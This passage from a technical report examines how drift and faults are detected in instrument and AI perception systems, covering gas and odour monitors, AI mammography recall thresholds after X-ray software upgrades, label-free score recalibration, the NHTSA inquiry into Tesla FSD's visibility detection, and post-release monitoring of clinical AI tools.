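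Brattoli and colleagues also check the device every three months with clean gas and butanol, and plot the results on a Shewhart chart. In October 2025 and January 2026, the average readings were within 5% of the correct value. The proposed pass rule is weak because a device fails only if both its average is off by more than 35% and its repeat readings vary by more than 30%. A device that consistently read 60% too low would pass, although the control chart might still reveal the problem. The instrument was stable in the published results, so we can't tell from them whether the checks would catch a fault.

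*Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems (IOMS) in Practice* (Bax, 2026) describes a field test of two electronic noses at another waste plant, using samples not used in training. One device classified 28 of 29 samples correctly and the other 33 of 34. Each test included only four samples of clean air, too few to show reliably how often the devices would raise false alarms in ordinary air. The published estimates of odour strength had little overall bias, but their precision was 3.9, above the limit of 3 that Bax lists.

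A CEN working group is drafting a European standard for instrumental odour monitoring systems. Its first attempt failed, according to *Working Group 41 of CEN Dealing with IOMSs Met in Paris* (2025). The current draft of the first part, DIN's *Instrumental Odour Monitoring Systems (IOMS)* (2026), is dated November 2026 and warns that odourless compounds, background odours, humidity and temperature can interfere with readings and lead to false results. The second part covers quality assurance and the third field validation. In May 2026, Bax expected publication in 2027 and noted that the group had not yet set any acceptance limits.

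The engineering association IEEE is preparing a more general test for machine olfaction. The 2026 draft, described in *IEEE is in the last steps to release the P2520.1™/D21.5 Standard*, tests whether a device can tell three chemicals apart, recognise them and measure their concentrations. It still had to go to a ballot. The test would make devices easier to compare, but passing it would not show that a device can recognise the odours at a particular site.

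### What a reference check can miss

One test gas cannot verify every odour category. The English guidance for chimney monitors requires a test gas for every gas with an emission limit, unless the operator or supplier can show that drift in the readings for different gases is almost perfectly linearly related (R² of at least 0.99). Applying this rule to electronic noses is an inference, but few would probably qualify for the exception. At the landfill where the classifier confused fresh waste with leachate, the butanol reference corrected drift only for chemically similar odours.

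Errors can also build up between checks. If a sensor is equally likely to fail at any time, and the next check always reveals the fault, the failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average. That is 12 hours with daily checks and more than six weeks with quarterly ones. A sensor inside a mobile phone lost nearly all its response to ethanol within two weeks, so a similar device checked quarterly could be almost useless for most of the time between checks. A failed check casts doubt on every reading since the last successful one.

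The reference itself can be wrong. Working gas mixtures for chimney monitors have a tolerance of 2%, so a cylinder labelled 80 mg/m³ may contain only 78.4. In the CUSUM example, switching to that cylinder would add about 1.1 to the sum each week and trigger an alarm after five weeks, even if the monitor were stable. If the operator then adjusted the monitor to read 80, every later measurement would be about 2% too high.

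To avoid this, the English guidance recommends taking at least five readings with the old cylinder and five with the new one, then using the new average as the baseline. But if the monitor has drifted slightly without reaching the alarm limits, the new baseline includes that drift. A monitor that drifted down by 1.5 mg/m³ before each of three cylinder changes would end up reading 4.5 mg/m³ too low, although no reading had crossed the Shewhart limit of 3. The annual comparison could reveal the accumulated error if it were large enough, because the laboratory uses a separate reference method instead of the operator's cylinders.

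## Field records of AI perception: failures and the monitors meant to catch them

The operator of a chimney monitor can test it with a cylinder of known gas. Hospitals that use AI to read scans and drivers whose cars steer by camera rarely have such a convenient test. Several field records show what happened when the equipment supplying the images changed, and how people found out.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

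The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each set of images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Researchers tested how a commercial AI system called Mia would have made recall decisions at the breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland. They used old mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019, so Mia's recommendations did not affect anyone's care. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and recommends recall if the score reaches a threshold. The service's five X-ray machines were all the same model, and Mia's maker, Kheiron, had not evaluated the system on that model before.

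Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, compared with the 5.0% recalled by human readers. Yet Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. As with the pathology scanners, the scores had shifted relative to a fixed threshold.

The researchers gave Kheiron data from 16,204 of the visits to work out a local threshold, which exposed a second problem. On four of the machines, the share of women Mia would recall jumped, on a different date for each machine. Image metadata showed that each jump coincided with that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3–13.2% with the old version and 23.8–38.6% with the new one. The first human reader's rate stayed within 2.5–7.9% throughout.

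The different dates make this diagnosis convincing, because a change in the patients would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Mia had not changed either.

Kheiron then set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. The table shows the effect on 45,444 visits that Kheiron had not used to set the thresholds.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
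|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds cut unnecessary recalls from 21,631 to 5,619, but with them Mia missed 21 cancers that it would have flagged at the original threshold. Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. The comparison somewhat favours the human reader, because the 303 cancers include only those that routine screening had found.

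The service's next study, reported by de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used a later version of Mia on mammograms from 10,889 women as they came in during 2023. When Mia recommended recall and the human readers did not, senior readers looked again, which led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses. Because of the earlier result, the service paused all changes to the X-ray machines' hardware and software during the study. This protected the study, but a screening service can't postpone upgrades indefinitely.

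Even with the pause, the thresholds may have been out of date. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the start, but the team lacked the time and approvals, so it used thresholds based on the older images. Mia recommended recall for 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a change in machine software before the study began could explain the difference.

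The largest fault in the live study was an old coding error, unrelated to image quality, that ended the machine operator's computer session after 30 minutes without activity. As a result, the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those who attended, never reached Mia. These women still received the usual two human readings. If the service had already replaced one reader with AI, it would have needed a way to notice that the AI's answer was missing.

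### Newer machines in London

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Google's mammography AI. They first tested it on old images from 115,973 women at five UK services. It would have recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older model of Hologic machine and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer one, the model Aberdeen used.

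The team then connected the AI to two London services for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 cases, but its answers did not influence care. The team had set the initial thresholds using images from about 2016. After two weeks, they compared the AI's recall rate with the first human reader's and changed the thresholds.

| | AI, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
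|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met that target, but service 2 remained more than five points above. The AI ranked the cases as well as it had in the older images, with an AUROC of 0.98 for individual breasts.

The machines were probably only part of the cause. Kelly and colleagues also found that human readers had become more cautious about recalling women since 2016, and that cancer was more common among women in the second period than in the first. All of these changes affect the recall rate.

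Mammography settings also vary widely across the UK. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected settings from 498 systems, covering just over a year. Each of the seven models in use had between two and seven software versions running. One model had ten different image-processing settings. Some Siemens machines gave 80% of the standard X-ray dose, while others gave 150%. Mackenzie and colleagues did not test how these differences affect an AI system, and some probably have no effect.

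The audit also shows why a hospital may struggle to predict the effect of an upgrade. Manufacturers' release notes are not always complete, and processing settings are often recorded as a string of letters and numbers with no key. A hospital sometimes can't reverse a bad upgrade, unlike a developer who has kept the old version of a neural network.

### Realigning the scores without labels

Setting a new threshold took Kheiron thousands of cases, including confirmed cancers. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a method that needs no diagnoses. Several of them worked for Kheiron. The method assumes that a new machine changes the AI's scores but not the mix of patients, so it adjusts the new scores until their distribution matches the old one:

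s_corrected = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

Here F_new(s) is the share of scores on the new machine at or below s, and F_old⁻¹ gives the score that had the same rank on the old machine. Suppose a woman scores 0.6 on the new machine, higher than 90% of women's scores there. If a score of 0.3 was higher than 90% of women's scores on the old machine, her corrected score is 0.3.

The team trained a mammography classifier, set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine and applied it to images from three other makes. They measured the result with Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. On an IMS Giotto machine, the correction raised the index from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE machines, it hardly changed the index but brought sensitivity and specificity back to roughly the intended balance. Mammograms from about 250 women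 on the new machine were enough for the correction, and a busy service can collect that many in days.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images. The classifier's balance shifted abruptly, and the method soon restored it using the previous two weeks of images. A real upgrade may alter images in more complicated ways.

The method can't repair a classifier that has become worse at ranking patients, because it keeps the scores in the same order. It also assumes that cancer is about as common as before. In Aberdeen, routine screening found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the earlier study and 9.7 in the later one, a rise that de Vries and colleagues think may be partly due to screening delays during the pandemic. A modest change like this would probably do little harm, but a large one could.

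The formula also prevents the recall rate from serving as an alarm. A threshold that used to flag 10% of women will still flag about 10% after every correction, whatever has happened to the images or the patients. A hospital using the method would need to monitor the size of the correction instead. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that people can look for other causes.

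### Cameras that may not recognise poor visibility

A car that steers by camera has to detect when glare, fog or dirt stops the camera from seeing the road. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, is examining whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), does this reliably. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Tesla introduced software to detect degraded visibility as part of that change, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

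NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA linked nine incidents to the allegation, one of them fatal. Just Auto reports that the agency was also examining six more crashes that might be related.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the latest status in its published documents. It wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed by then, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

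These conclusions are not a finding that the vehicles are defective. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, in this case by about September 2027, and then closes the case or pushes for a recall. The agency still has to examine how well an updated version of Tesla's detection software works and which vehicles can use it. Just Auto reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it.

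The record also starts from crashes, so it can't show how often the software detected poor visibility and warned the driver in time. Estimating that would require data from drives in which nothing went wrong.

The suspected failure resembles that of a poisoned catalytic gas detector, which reads zero whether or not gas is present, though this comparison is an inference. Software that fails to detect a vehicle through an obscured camera may likewise produce the same output as on an empty road. The system then depends on a separate check of the camera, and NHTSA is investigating that check.

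### When the patients change

Some failures would happen even with perfect instruments. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed seven models for nine years. The models used clinical data, not images, to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their risk estimates became less accurate. The rate of kidney injury had changed over time, and so had its relationship to the models' inputs.

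A change in how common a disease is can produce this error by itself. Suppose a certain blood result is four times as common in patients with a disease as in other patients. A patient with that result has a 31% chance of having the disease if 10% of patients have it, and a 50% chance if 20% do. A model trained when the rate was 10% would still output 31% after the rate rose to 20%. It would still rank patients correctly, and a test of the blood analyser would find nothing wrong.

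If only the disease's frequency has changed, a hospital that knows the new figure can correct the stated risks. Castro and colleagues conclude that correcting for a change in how the disease shows itself in the body requires strong assumptions about the nature of that change.

Such changes can be slow. Guan and colleagues also describe a test of models that predicted hospital deaths, using 1.83 million Maryland discharge records. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training, then needed retraining as their performance gradually declined. Many electronic noses have needed recalibration much sooner, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

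### What an alarm without labels can detect

The recall rate worked as an alarm in London because it can be measured without diagnoses and responds quickly. Suppose an AI system normally recalls 10% of women and a service screens 250 a week. The AI should recall about 25 women a week, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so a control chart with limits three standard deviations from the mean would raise an alarm at 40. If an upgrade tripled the rate, the AI would recall about 75 women a week, and the service would know within a week.

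A rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. Only about two of those 250 women would have a cancer that screening normally finds. If the AI began to miss half of these cancers while the recall rate stayed normal, the difference would be about one more missed cancer a week.

Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers. The two London services found 73 during the study, so at that rate finding enough would take four to six months. Checking each ethnic or age group separately would take far longer. The team also found that the women attending varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

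Monitors that have labels can raise needless alarms. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) presents a prototype in which language models monitor image classifiers and retrain them when performance falls. The prototype raised an alarm if any of several measures fell by more than 5%. In tests on 18 classifiers and five public collections of medical images, it flagged eight classifiers for retraining.

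Six of those eight alarms came from collections that the researchers had split at random, so there was no change over time to detect. Tzanis and Klontzas attribute the differences in those collections to chance variation between samples. With several measures for each category, one can easily fall 5% by chance. A statistical test with a fixed false-alarm rate, like those Dolin and colleagues recommend, would reduce this problem.

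The other two alarms came from chest X-rays that the researchers had divided by date. One classifier's recall, the share of a category's images that it identifies correctly, had fallen by 40.6% for one of its two categories. Retraining brought its measures back to within about 2% of their original values, so the procedure can work when correct labels are available. But Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that in hospitals these labels often arrive late or not at all.

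### Surveillance plans and rules

Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US medical regulator, the FDA, had a plan for surveillance after release. Guan and colleagues report that the FDA had listed 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025. The 9% figure does not show how many tools are monitored, because a company may neglect its plan, and a hospital may monitor a tool whose maker has no plan.

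Dolin and colleagues report that FDA guidance on medical software emphasises continued evaluation with real-world data, and that NIST, the US standards institute, treats monitoring after release as essential to managing AI risks. Tzanis and Klontzas note that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies to monitor high-risk AI systems once they are on the market.

The FDA also lets companies describe future changes to an AI device and the limits those changes must stay within. This helps when a company updates its own AI, but in Aberdeen the AI stayed the same and another company's X-ray machine changed. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore assign responsibility jointly to AI suppliers, machine manufacturers, screening units and the medical physics departments that test the machines. This works only if the people who install an upgrade tell the people who monitor the AI.

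These expectations are much less specific than the European standard for chimney monitors, probably in part because correct answers are harder to get in medicine.

### Labels from clinicians and their reports

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes software installed at six Canadian hospitals. The software first runs each new AI model without showing clinicians its results. On every run, it records the inputs, outputs and model version so that staff can look for drift. It also prompts clinicians to say whether they agree with the AI's answers.

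Clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute rated only 14.9% of the reports over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of their 638 ratings were positive. The true approval rate across all reports could be anywhere from about 12%, if they would have rejected every unrated report, to about 97%, if they would have approved every one. Both extremes are implausible, but the range cannot be narrowed from the ratings alone. Clinicians also look more often at cases that the AI has flagged or that seem wrong, so Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating agreement as an unbiased measure of accuracy.

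The programme's simpler checks produced clearer results. Of 607 jobs sent to the heart models between June and July 2026, 92 failed, all because the study contained no images of the required type. The software shows why whenever a model doesn't run, which would have exposed a fault like the missing images in Aberdeen. An audit of the models waiting for approval also found missing files and one model whose documentation named the wrong type of scan. None of those models had reached clinicians.

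Radiologists' reports are another source of labels, since hospitals already produce one for every scan. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used them to monitor a commercial AI tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. They collected 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models processed each report's conclusion and classified whether the radiologist had found a bleed, and the team combined the models' answers by vote.

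Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mainly those where the vote disagreed with the AI tool. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to label. In the rest, the best single language model found 85% of the bleeds the radiologists had identified. Accuracy on ordinary reports was probably higher, because the sample was mostly disagreements.

The tool's measured performance depended on which language models supplied the labels. Flanders and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the same scans and the same answers from the tool, the score was 0.522 against labels from GPT-4o alone and 0.571 against the vote of all nine models. A hospital that switched language models for labeling could therefore see the tool's score change when its performance had not.

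Flanders and colleagues prefer the combined vote, which they call more reliable. Its higher score is weak evidence of reliability, because the score measures how well the labels agree with the tool being tested, and labels that repeated the tool's mistakes would score even higher. Voting also can't remove errors that the language models share. All nine received the same instructions, and the models often mistook scalp bleeding for bleeding inside the skull.

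A more basic problem is that the radiologists had seen the AI tool's result before writing their reports. The more they trusted the tool, the higher its detection rate would appear. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the tool detects 80. Without seeing its results, the radiologists would find those 80 and 18 of the other 20. The tool would then appear to detect 80 out of 98, or 82%, which is close to the true 80%. But if the tool's negative results reassured them and they found only 12 of the other 20, it would appear to detect 80 out of 92, or 87%.

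Screening has a different problem, because doctors confirm a cancer only if someone decides to investigate. In the live Aberdeen study, Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. Senior readers took a second look and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Some of the other 1,290 could have a cancer that becomes apparent only later, so the team needs three years of follow-up to find out how many of the flags were false alarms.

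Waiting for later cancers to appear can greatly change the measured sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only cancers found by screening at the time, but 54.1% when they included cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. Some of those later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so neither figure is the single correct one. A hospital that compared an early figure for this year with a complete figure for an earlier year would see a difference even if the AI performed the same in both years.

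An independent test gives better labels. At two of the Canadian hospitals, researchers tested an AI system that uses X-ray video to estimate how well the heart pumps, comparing its estimates with ultrasound scans done within seven days of the X-ray in 207 patients. The AI's AUROC was 0.90 for identifying patients whose heart pumped out 40% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. Agreement was worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later, possibly because the heart had changed in the meantime.

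A reference gas avoids most of these difficulties. The operator knows the correct answer before the test, gets the result within minutes and chooses the gas without first looking at the instrument's reading.

### Fixed test objects and stored cases

Hospitals already have one counterpart to a reference gas. To check image quality, UK medical physics departments regularly X-ray a phantom, a test object containing structures that imitate those in a breast. One department in the audit by Mackenzie and colleagues tests each machine about every six months. It compared two phantom images taken five months apart on the same machine, before and after a software change, and found that the later image had visibly higher contrast.

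Staff could therefore use a phantom to detect changes in a machine, especially if they used it immediately before and after each upgrade. It is less suitable for testing the AI. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that the common UK phantom does not look much like a breast, and that image-processing software may treat it differently from real tissue. An AI system's score for it might mean very little. Individual phantoms of this type also differ, so staff have to use the same one each time. De Vries and colleagues suggest more realistic breast phantoms for monitoring AI.

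Stored mammograms from women whose outcomes are known would solve the problem of realism. Staff could plant them among new cases and check that the AI still gave the expected answers. None of the screening studies tested this procedure, which is inferred from how the systems work. The check would reveal an unannounced change in the AI or a fault in the connection to it. But it would have missed the upgrade in Aberdeen, because archived images don't pass through the X-ray machine's new software.

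Keeping the raw data from X-rays could close much of that gap. An X-ray machine first records raw data, then processes them into the image that people and AI systems read. Mackenzie and colleagues note that hospitals rarely keep the raw data for long. If a service stored raw data from 100 healthy women, it could process the data with both the old and new software before an upgrade and run the AI on both sets of images. With recall rates like those in Aberdeen, the AI would flag about 10 women in the first set and about 30 in the second. Repeating the test with known cancers would show whether the AI still found them.

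Even this test would miss a worn detector or a change in X-ray dose, which affect the raw data. Tests with phantoms could catch some of those faults. Neither test would reveal a change in the patients, so a service would still need to follow up the women it screens.
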